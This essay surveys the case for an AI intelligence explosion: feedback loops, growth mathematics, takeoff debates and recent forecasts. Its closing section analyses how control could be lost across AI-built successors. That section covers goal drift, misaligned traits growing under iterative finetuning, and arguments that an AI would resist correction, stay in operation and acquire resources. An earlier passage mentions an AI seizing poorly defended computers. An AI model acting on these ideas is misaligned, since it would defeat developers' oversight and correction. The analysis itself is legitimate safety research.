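If quick feedback matters this much, AI might rapidly get better at AI research without improving as much elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. In their model, "narrow" capabilities help to improve algorithms, and "broad" ones determine what AI contributes to the economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to feed back into AI research for the loop to work. A company's AI could therefore train each new model far more efficiently than the last, while the models' medical skills improve slowly for lack of medical data.

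Even narrow progress would probably extend to much of mathematics and software, so people outside AI companies would notice it. It could also spread to other fields. While trying to raise a benchmark score, an AI might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use, and either discovery would help with medicine too. Still, narrow acceleration is a real possibility, and people could easily mistake it for an acceleration in everything if most of the evidence came from programming tests.

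Progress could be just as uneven within AI research. Take the earlier example of a training process with two steps that use equal amounts of compute. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the steps, overall efficiency is given by

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

If both start at 1 and AI can improve only the second step, the first doubling of *A*₂ raises overall efficiency by a third. The next three raise it by 20%, 11% and 6%. Even if AI doubles *A*₂ faster and faster, nearly all the compute soon goes to the first step, and the growth spurt ends. Another could begin if AI learned to improve the first step as well.

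Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take little compute to check, such as making a finished model run faster. New network designs take more compute to check, because a design that does well in a small test may do poorly in a large one. If they are right, the first growth spurts may end when further progress depends on new designs, which need the most compute to test.

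### More chips and more money

Nearly all these limits would matter less if AI also helped companies get more compute. It could design better chips, help manufacture more of them, and earn money to pay for both. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes an economic model in which AI research, chip research and the rest of the economy all feed into one another. Progress that stalls for lack of chips could resume when more arrive.

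These loops may be stronger than the software loop. Diminishing returns have historically been much milder in computer hardware than in other fields. In the model, automating a task in hardware research therefore does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods and services. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

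Davidson and colleagues calculate that growth would become explosive if AI automated only 13% of tasks in every part of the economy. "Explosive" means that output goes to infinity in finite time, which describes the equations more than anything that could literally happen. The calculation also assumes a *σ* of 1 between tasks, which rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. The economists consider such bottlenecks important. They find that AI can overcome them if it takes over new tasks quickly enough, but they don't show that it will.

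Even if the hardware loops are strong, they are slow, because factories have to make new chips and builders have to put up data centres for them. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a range of five to twenty years for the loops outside software, compared with a few months for the software loop. In the model, output could take many decades to go to infinity if the loops were only just strong enough. But it took less than six years in one simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that software research is fully automated and AI does 5% of the tasks elsewhere, and leaves out the bottlenecks.

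The money loop has already started to some extent. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and the world's stock of AI compute has doubled about every seven months since 2022. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, outside investors have paid for most of the companies' spending, so the growth in compute depends on what investors expect AI to earn as well as on what it earns now. Local opposition is another obstacle, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Spending on chips also can't grow faster than the economy forever, so the money loop will eventually weaken unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

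## How fast and how far improvement could go

Even if the feedback is strong enough to speed up AI progress and no shortage of chips or data stops it, AI might take anywhere from days to decades to get far beyond human ability, or it might never get there. The speed depends on how the rate of improvement changes over time and how long each round of improvement takes. How far AI can improve depends on how high the limit on its ability is.

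### Exponential growth and faster kinds

A quantity grows exponentially if every doubling takes the same time, as savings do at a fixed interest rate, though people often use the word for any fast growth. If the doublings keep getting shorter, growth is faster than exponential. In some of these cases, the equations have the quantity reaching infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

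These kinds of growth can be surprisingly close together. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared several simple equations for a quantity *x*, which stands here for AI ability. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, starts *x* at 1 and has it grow at first by 1 per unit of time. If the unit is a year, his formulas give these results:

| Rate of change in *x* | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
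|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 2.7 | 148 | 22,000 |
| *x*^1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | infinite |
| *x* × (1 + log *x*) | 5.6 | about 10^64 | about 10^9,565 |

The equation in the first row gives exponential growth. Raising its exponent from 1 to 1.1 makes it reach infinity after ten years, and an exponent of 1.01 would do so after a hundred. The equation in the last row stays far ahead of the *x*^1.1 equation until almost the tenth year, yet it never reaches infinity. So an equation that reaches infinity doesn't necessarily describe the fastest growth over the years people care about.

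The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, preferred growth like that in the last row. In the *Singularity is Near Appendix*, he wrote that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The equation must stop being accurate before the date when it reaches infinity, but the infinity doesn't show how long before.

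It would also be hard to tell from the data which kind of growth was happening. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, noted that a curve heading for infinity might look exponential for a while. Observers could also wrongly conclude that growth was heading for infinity because it was faster than exponential. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but Ord points out that it would never reach infinity if the pattern continued.

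### Why the length of each turn matters

In 1985, Solomonoff worked out what would happen if AI took over the research that makes computers cheaper. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every four years, and that it would double in two if AI made the community of computer scientists twice as large. His equations were

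rate of change in *c* = *R* × *x*

growth rate of *x* = constant × *c*

where *c* is the size of the community, including AI, *x* is computing power per dollar and *R* is yearly spending on AI researchers. Cheaper computing adds researchers, who make computing cheaper still. For any spending above zero, *c* goes to infinity, and for the three levels he tried this took between about 4.6 and 21.5 years. Solomonoff didn't take this literally. "Though infinity is a bit high", he wrote, he thought a hundredfold increase within about 11 years very likely.

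Ord uses a simpler version with the same arithmetic as Chalmers's explosion of speed. If computer speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Ord's objection is that improvement comes in separate turns of a loop. An AI helps to build a better AI, and only when the better one is running can it start on the next. Each turn adds a finite amount of ability, so any finite number of turns leads to a finite total, however large the gains are. Ability can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many turns finish before it. For that, the generation times must shrink towards zero so fast that their sum stays finite:

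*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … < ∞

If generations take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and the times keep halving forever, they add up to 48 months. But if they take 24, 12, 8 and 6 months (24 divided by the generation's number), the total grows without limit, even though the times also shrink towards zero. Ord proves that there is a singularity exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the gains in ability don't. The size of each gain matters little. Adding one point of ability per generation is enough if the times shrink fast enough, and even enormous gains won't produce a singularity if the times shrink too slowly.

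Generation times probably can't approach zero. Suppose each generation takes at least three months. The doublings then take 24, 12, 6, 3, 3 and 3 months. After 45 months, the computers are 16 times as fast as at the start, the same as without the minimum. Three months later, they are 32 times as fast, whereas without the minimum their speed would be infinite. From then on, speed doubles every three months, which is a sixteenfold increase each year. By the end of the fifth year, the computers are 512 times as fast as at the start.

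Growth could still be faster than exponential if the gains got bigger while the turns stayed the same length. If successive three-month turns multiplied ability by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, the doubling time would shrink towards zero, but ability would stay finite because the generation time would still be three months.

This is a convincing argument against improvement reaching infinity in a finite time, as it does after 18 months in Bostrom's equation. It is much less reassuring about danger because, as Ord notes, if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

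### How long the loops take today

An agent can redesign its own scaffold in seconds. Karpathy's autoresearch loop takes about five minutes per experiment. Training runs for leading models can take three months or more, and a new chip plant or data centre takes years. Ord estimates that the longest improvement loops, such as designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, take decades.

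The short loops can't simply replace the long ones. Ord expects that a fixed model rewriting its scaffold will quickly run out of improvements, because the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI good at research. This fits Weco's experiments, in which the gains may have been levelling off after about a week.

Developers can avoid some of the long training runs by training an existing model further. Chan and colleagues also suggest more efficient training, which would produce an equally good model in less time. But a company wants each model to be better than the last, so it may use the saved time to train a better model instead of finishing sooner.

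Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. At first, human researchers would improve AI at an exponential pace. As AI took over more of the work, each round of improvement would take less time, and growth would be faster than exponential. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again, but at a much faster rate. Finally, it would slow as AI approached some ceiling. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which could be the beginning of the second phase or a one-time speed-up.

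Even if a measurement really did go to infinity, the AI's abilities might still be limited. Engineers often measure a machine's reliability by the average time between failures. Suppose an AI doing bookkeeping fails once in a hundred hours, then once in a thousand, and eventually never. Its time between failures is now infinite, but only because its accuracy has reached 100%, and it may still be unable to learn a new trade. Ord warns that METR's time horizons are similar. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR tests, but other systems could still be far more intelligent.

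### A sudden jump or a steep climb

According to AI Impacts, Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it lasts minutes to days, "moderate" if it lasts months or years, and "slow" if it lasts decades or centuries. The best-known dispute over takeoff began in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI could suddenly get far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky (2008) thought an AI could improve itself dramatically within weeks or even hours. In *Hard Takeoff*, he argued that once an AI's improvements feed into its ability to improve, they will either die out quickly or accelerate rapidly, which he called going "FOOM". A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he considered unlikely. He also thought a slowly improving AI might suddenly get far more computing power, for example by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet, and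 that this could make its improvements self-sustaining. He expected the biggest jump when AI could do AI theory as human researchers do.

The claim that a gentle takeoff is unlikely seems weak. One reader replied that an exponential can have any growth rate, so no line separates slow from fast. When the returns to research effort (*r*) are slightly above or below 1, a thousandfold gain in efficiency can take between two and five years, an intermediate pace. Yudkowsky's point about extra computing power is also weaker now, because leading companies already run their models on vast numbers of chips. An AI that started on a thousand processors could multiply its computing power by thousands far more easily than one that already fills several data centres.

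Hanson expected growth to be spread across the economy. He described history as a series of exponential eras, each with a shorter doubling time than the last, so he expected a large acceleration at some point. But he thought AI developers would trade knowledge and components, much as companies do now, which would make it hard for one project to get far ahead.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later became the main defender of a continuous takeoff. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world a great deal. As AI Impacts explains, he proposed calling a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. "Slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the recent rate.

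Past economic growth offers some support for Christiano's view. AI Impacts found that before world output doubled over any given period, it had almost always doubled over a period four times as long. The only exceptions came before 3000 BC, and output figures for that era are little better than guesses.

However, output is an awkward measure of AI progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and still affect total output suddenly. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of the economy and grows tenfold every year, while the rest of the economy stays the same size. Total output goes from 100 to 109, then 199, then 1,099. The economy fails Christiano's test even though the AI sector grew at a constant rate.

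### Checking the predictions

Hanson has so far been wrong about how AI would begin. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected the first AIs to be uploads, human brains scanned and run as software, but language models arrived first. He also admired Cyc, Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, but today's leading models acquired their knowledge differently.

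Hanson did better at predicting what AI would need. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review that scores incidental predictions from the debate, credits him with expecting computing power to matter more than Yudkowsky did. It concludes that Hanson probably did slightly better overall. Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that developers mostly train new systems without reusing old ones, which doesn't fit the prediction that AI projects would trade what their systems have learned. Another thought researchers in 2008 could have made rapid progress on their existing hardware if they had had today's algorithms. Since people still disagree about who was right fifteen years later, the original predictions were probably too vague to be strong evidence for either side.

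In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. The announcement may not have met every condition of the bet, but Yudkowsky's forecast was better.

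If Yudkowsky gave the result a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, the outcome should double the weight we give to Yudkowsky's forecasts relative to Christiano's, provided we trust both figures. But neither had studied the question closely, and both thought the result unlikely. The result is stronger evidence that mathematical ability would improve quickly than that an AI would leap ahead overnight.

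AI has so far improved fairly continuously. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes AI as having become a bit more useful every month for years, although in early 2026 many experts began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. AI also began to help with AI research in stages, first with code and later with experiments. In 2008, one of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that self-improvement would begin more gently if people added skills to an AI one at a time.

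No single project has left the others far behind either. This counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's picture, but he expected the big jump only when AI could do AI theory itself, and people still do much of that work. Christiano's test is also undecided, since world output has not yet doubled within a four-year or a one-year period.

### How high the ceiling might be

The fifth premise is that AI ability can rise far above human level. Physics sets some limit. The solar system has only one star to supply energy, and even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and couldn't predict a chaotic system like the weather indefinitely. But Ord's list of possible ceilings includes several that AI might reach much earlier:

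- **Hardware:** the best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best computer physics allows.
- **Design:** the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other program could be on the same chips.
- **Data:** nobody has written down much of what people know, such as how a surgeon judges the pressure of a scalpel.
- **The seed:** the first AI might have flaws that prevent its successors from getting very far.

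The last of these matters especially for a modest general AI, because two weak systems that look equally promising might stop improving at very different levels of ability. Its developers could switch to another design, as they have done before, but if the system improved itself in a closed loop, nobody outside the loop would be there to notice that the design could go no further.

There is good evidence that progress doesn't naturally stop at human level in fields where a computer can check the answers. Chess and Go programs passed the best human players and kept improving. Yudkowsky also asked why diminishing returns should set in just at the level of the human brain, which would be an odd coincidence.

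The evidence is much weaker for fields without quick, reliable feedback. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would let today's designs and training methods succeed at tasks whose results are hard to score. So premise 5 seems to hold for mathematics and programming, and probably for large parts of AI research, but it is uncertain for intelligence in general.

Even if AI never became smarter than the best human researchers, companies could run a great many AI researchers at once. Chan and colleagues calculate that if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as current models, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

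### The objection from computational complexity

Another proposed ceiling is that some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that more computing power barely helps. If a problem with *n* variables takes 2^*n* steps, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more variables in the same time. If designing a mind is like this, a much more capable AI would make only slightly more progress than its makers.

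*Complexity no Bar to AI* rejects the objection that complexity will limit AI, but quotes a version of it by the writer and technologist Ramez Naam. Naam calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

That figure seems to be a mistake. If the team could build something twice as intelligent as itself, then by the same rule, the AI could build something 2.8 times as intelligent as the team in the same amount of time, or about 40% more intelligent than the AI itself. The next system would reach 3.4 and the series would level off at 4, so Naam was right that the gains would fade. But this assumes that every AI designs its successor from scratch. If each one starts from the existing design, the same rule gives steady progress with no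 ceiling and no explosion.

The broader objection relies on results about hard problems, but these usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases, which an AI rarely needs. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a famous hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Naam's own example was protein folding, where DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later made very good predictions without simulating all the physics.

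In October 2026, AI overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many hardness results, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve up to three variables. It held that the worst-case time needed to solve this problem must grow exponentially with *n*. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found without human input.

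Results that relied on the hypothesis have lost that support, so some problems may be easier than researchers thought. The refutation also shows why an unproven assumption should not be treated as a limit on AI. But the refutation does not make 3-SAT easy. Suppose a method needed 2^√*n* steps, which is far less than exponential. With 10,000 variables, it would still take 2^100 steps, or about 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second.

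No one knows whether problems like 3-SAT have methods whose running time grows only as a fixed power of *n*, a question known as P versus NP. The answer may matter less for AI than it seems. The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues that if no such methods exist, the limit might well apply to human brains as well as to computers. To surpass people, machines would only need better rules of thumb than evolution gave us.

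## What researchers and forecasters expect

Forecasters can extend a trend, simulate how AI speeds up AI research, or survey experts. A trend can end without warning, and a simulation needs inputs that nobody has measured well. The experts who know most about AI research often work for companies that sell AI, which could bias their answers. The resulting forecasts range from 2027 to 2050 or later, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

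### Extending a trend

Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's time horizons and tentatively conclude that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete AI research projects that take people several months. Such a calculation can start from METR's November figures, according to which the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a week. A three-month project takes 13 weeks, so the horizon would have to double about 3.7 times. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would complete such projects half the time by about the end of 2027. Reaching an 80% success rate would take roughly two more doublings, until mid-2028.

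A fairly large change in the growth rate would not move this date by many years. If horizons went back to doubling every seven months, AI would reach 50% success around the start of 2029.

A bigger worry is that a three-month research project may differ from METR's tasks in more than length. The researcher has to pick the question and may realise in week five that it was the wrong one. METR's tasks mostly come with a clear goal, so an AI could have a horizon of several months on them and still need a person to choose and redirect its projects. The trend could also slow if companies run short of data or of compute for reinforcement learning.

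In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) drew on many trends to estimate at least a 60% chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. His evidence is strongest for engineering. On SWE-bench, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI can do the later training of small language models, the best systems scored 25% to 28%, while the versions trained by human experts scored 51%.

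Clark put the chance of a model training its successor at only 30% for 2027, because he thought AI research needs some creativity that AI had not yet clearly shown. AI's later refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis weakens that reason, at least for fields where a computer can check the result. Clark also said that if no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

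Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out that Anthropic's public warnings about self-improvement are also "a positioning play", since the company presents itself as the responsible AI developer. In its September 2026 report on research acceleration, OpenAI set a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The target shows what the company is trying to do more than how likely it is to succeed. OpenAI reported meeting its previous target, an automated research "intern" by September 2026, though this was its own assessment.

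### Simulating the feedback

Trend lines leave out the possibility that AI will speed up its own improvement. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought simulated this for a company that has fully automated AI research. Their simulation has four main inputs:

- how much automation speeds up software progress at first
- the returns to research effort, *r*
- how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel
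- how far software can improve before it reaches a limit

Forethought ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. It estimates that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. A "year of progress" includes the recent gains from additional compute, which the simulated company has to match with better software alone.

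This makes the limit on software improvement very important, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles every four and a half months and growing compute normally contributes just as much. Three years of progress then equals 16 doublings, and ten years equals about 53. If software can improve only a millionfold, or 20 doublings, the company can fit three years of progress into one year but can't fit ten years of progress into it, however strong the feedback is.

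Nobody knows where the limit is. Forethought estimated it by asking various people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. Critics thought the range was far too narrow, and Forethought replied that it was "totally fair" to use a wider one and give more weight to dramatic explosions. The range for *r* is also a problem because it includes values well below 1. Forethought describes the model as "extremely basic" and doesn't have much confidence in the specific numbers. The model is mainly useful for showing which inputs matter.

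### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In the best-known forecast of this kind, a story called *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI going from full automation of programming to superintelligence within a year. They chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year, though they thought a later date was more likely than not. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had moved his median forecast from 2027 to 2028 by publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. FutureSearch (2025), which worked on the timeline forecast, expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

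The team, now called the AI Futures Project, has since changed its dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

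The largest change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean that a company would do better with AI doing all the research than with the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

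Simple extrapolations of AI's research judgment, Anthropic's level of automation and staff's reported productivity gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters also kept only the runs of their full simulation in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, which is how they interpret METR's findings. The median date in those runs was February 2027. When they also required the runs to match a slower pace in May, the dates moved later.

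The February 2027 date deserves little weight. Even in the most aggressive version of the August model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues haven't worked out why the model was wrong, and the few runs that match METR's estimate may match it for the wrong reasons. The simple extrapolations avoid this problem, but most rely on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

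### What a doubled pace implies

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR who didn't work on the report, considers it the most important news about AI risk in years. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold.

Her reasoning starts from the fact that progress comes from both compute and software. Suppose each used to contribute half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. But software research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and can partly replace each other, then

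speed-up of researchers = (speed-up of software progress)²

so the researchers have to work nine times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three for software, which gives four to nine for labour. She raises this to perhaps ten, because several months of faster research have already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve.

If each gain in speed brings the next one sooner, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the squaring also magnifies errors. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes models from all developers, the same steps give a speed-up of 1.8 for software and about 3.2 for researchers. Even a large speed-up doesn't prove that the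 gains will compound.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks some people have overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but says that without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, long the main defender of a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon.

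### Asking researchers

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that once AI does nearly all research, feedback could speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. Twenty-nine percent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about an even chance, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. In the survey's 2023 round, slightly more than half gave the argument at least an even chance.

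For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine in universities. They asked how AI would change AI research, whether the researchers expected an intelligence explosion, whether companies would release the AI systems involved, and what should be done about the risks.

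Twenty of the 25 people named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Most described a similar path, from good coding assistants to AI that does research by itself. But 16 also had technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

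Company researchers mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles, such as AI's difficulty in recognising a truly new idea. The company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Some academics said that scepticism is part of their culture, and that a colleague who talks about an intelligence explosion may look like a crackpot. Incentives and selection also matter, since companies have investors to impress and people who believe strongly in the technology are more likely to join them. The split isn't perfect, as one company researcher thought self-improvement was already happening and would remain gradual.

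Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part, and they found ten of those through personal contacts and recommendations. The study is therefore better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. It is also more than a year old. One company researcher guessed that a time horizon of 40 hours was about five doublings away, at four months each, which would have been spring 2027. Models reached it by November 2026.

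### Why the dates are so far apart

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers outperform the best human researchers working without AI | Probably 2027 |
| OpenAI (a target) | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI can complete AI research projects that take people months | Mid-2028 |
| Clark | A frontier model can train its successor by itself | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
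| Superforecasters | AI outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. (Superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records.) The survey asked when most of the panel would agree that a certain kind of AI system exists. The system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, in every such occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A company could automate all of its AI research years earlier with a system that it never sells and that is mediocre at law.

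The median expert gave this event an 80% chance of happening before 2100, and the median date of 2050 applies only if it does. Someone who held both median views would therefore put the chance of it happening by 2050 at about 40%.

The forecasts cover different events, but that explains only part of the gap between them. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave a similar milestone only a 25% chance of being reached by 2039, even assuming it is reached this century.

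Much of this disagreement is about bottlenecks. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a view in which scarce compute slows AI progress, while regulation and the time it takes to build factories slow AI's effect on the economy. On this view, AI improves and automates work gradually, over decades. The *AI 2027* team replies that smarter researchers use compute better. If algorithms account for half of progress and improve ten times as fast, overall progress is at least five times as fast, even if compute stops growing. This assumes that fixed compute doesn't also slow the improvement of algorithms.

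In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This is a good reason to expect a long delay in hospitals, but a weaker one for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research almost at once.

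Forecasters also don't see the same evidence. The institute's panel answered months before METR published its report, and its forecasts may already be too cautious. The median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. If METR's 80% horizon is still about a quarter of its 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is now around ten hours, which is longer than the eight hours in those forecasts.

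Anthropic's staff can see the evidence the company redacted from METR's report, but they have a stake in what others believe. Outsiders may soon see even less. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release.

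## How control could be lost over a chain of AI-built successors

Good's condition applies only to the first ultraintelligent machine, which must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In an intelligence explosion, that machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and people are less and less involved. Every machine in the chain then has to be docile and able to build a docile successor.

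Developers already find it hard to make a single AI do what they intend. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, describes an AI that learned to open locked chests in a simulated world. There were always more chests than keys in training, so each key it collected let it open another chest. When researchers moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half were useless. It had apparently learned to value keys for their own sake. An AI that trains its successor could likewise give it goals it did not intend, even if it uses the same rewards that its developers used.

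### How goals could drift

Suppose each generation keeps 99% of what mattered in its predecessor's goals, the errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. After *n* generations, 0.99^*n* of the original remains, or about 61% after fifty. Fifty generations would take more than twelve years if each needed a three-month training run, but less than a year if each took a week.

Nobody knows how to measure a percentage of a goal, and some losses matter far more than others. For example, an AI could keep nearly everything its developers wanted and lose only its honesty. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. If each generation added a 1% loss and overseers could undo half of the accumulated error every time, the remaining loss would settle at about 1%, however long the chain. But a flawed AI may be worse at noticing flaws in its successor. If the loss starts at 1% and grows by a tenth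 with each generation, 56% of the original goals remain after twenty generations and 18% after thirty.

Anthropic thinks its models might become good enough at research to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. But it also thinks the rare misalignment in today's models might become more frequent and less understood as they build their successors.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to a trait when each model trains on text written by the one before. The researchers gave open models one of seven traits, including flattery, misalignment and a superstitious belief in luck. The traits mostly stayed the same or faded. In one set of 270 trials, a trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale only 12 times. Growth was also fragile. In one case, adding two examples to the 24 used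 to create the trait made it fade instead of grow. Some models whose traits grew ended up writing little but emojis.

The exception came when the researchers trained the same model over successive rounds to prefer its latest answers to those of the original model. Traits then often grew while the text stayed fairly coherent. Restarting from the original model each round almost always prevented this. The experiments were small, but the exception is worrying for a fast improvement loop because continuing to train an existing model is one of the main ways to shorten the generation time.

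### Why an AI might protect its goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a reason to expect less drift. An AI can predict that a successor with a different goal will do less to achieve the AI's current goal. So whatever that goal is, the AI has a reason to keep it intact when it improves itself. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* credits Omohundro and Bostrom with the broader argument that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to stay in operation, acquire resources, improve its abilities and resist attempts to change what it wants.

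This is reassuring only if the goals are right to begin with. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has the same reason to protect it, including from developers who want to fix it. An AI that wants to pass on its goal could also fail, since it might train its successor as imperfectly as people trained it. Any drift in the successor's goals could then become permanent because, as Salib points out, the successor would want to preserve its new goals.

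The argument is about systems that have stable goals and plan ahead to achieve them. Present-day models only partly fit that description, so the argument is a better guide to what much more capable AI might do than to what a modest general AI would do.

### Proving that a successor is safe

An AI that wanted to pass on its goals would have to decide whether to trust its successor. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an idealised version of this problem in which an AI, like the Gödel machine, acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goals. They called such an AI a "tiling agent" if it would approve building a similar AI, which would approve another in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

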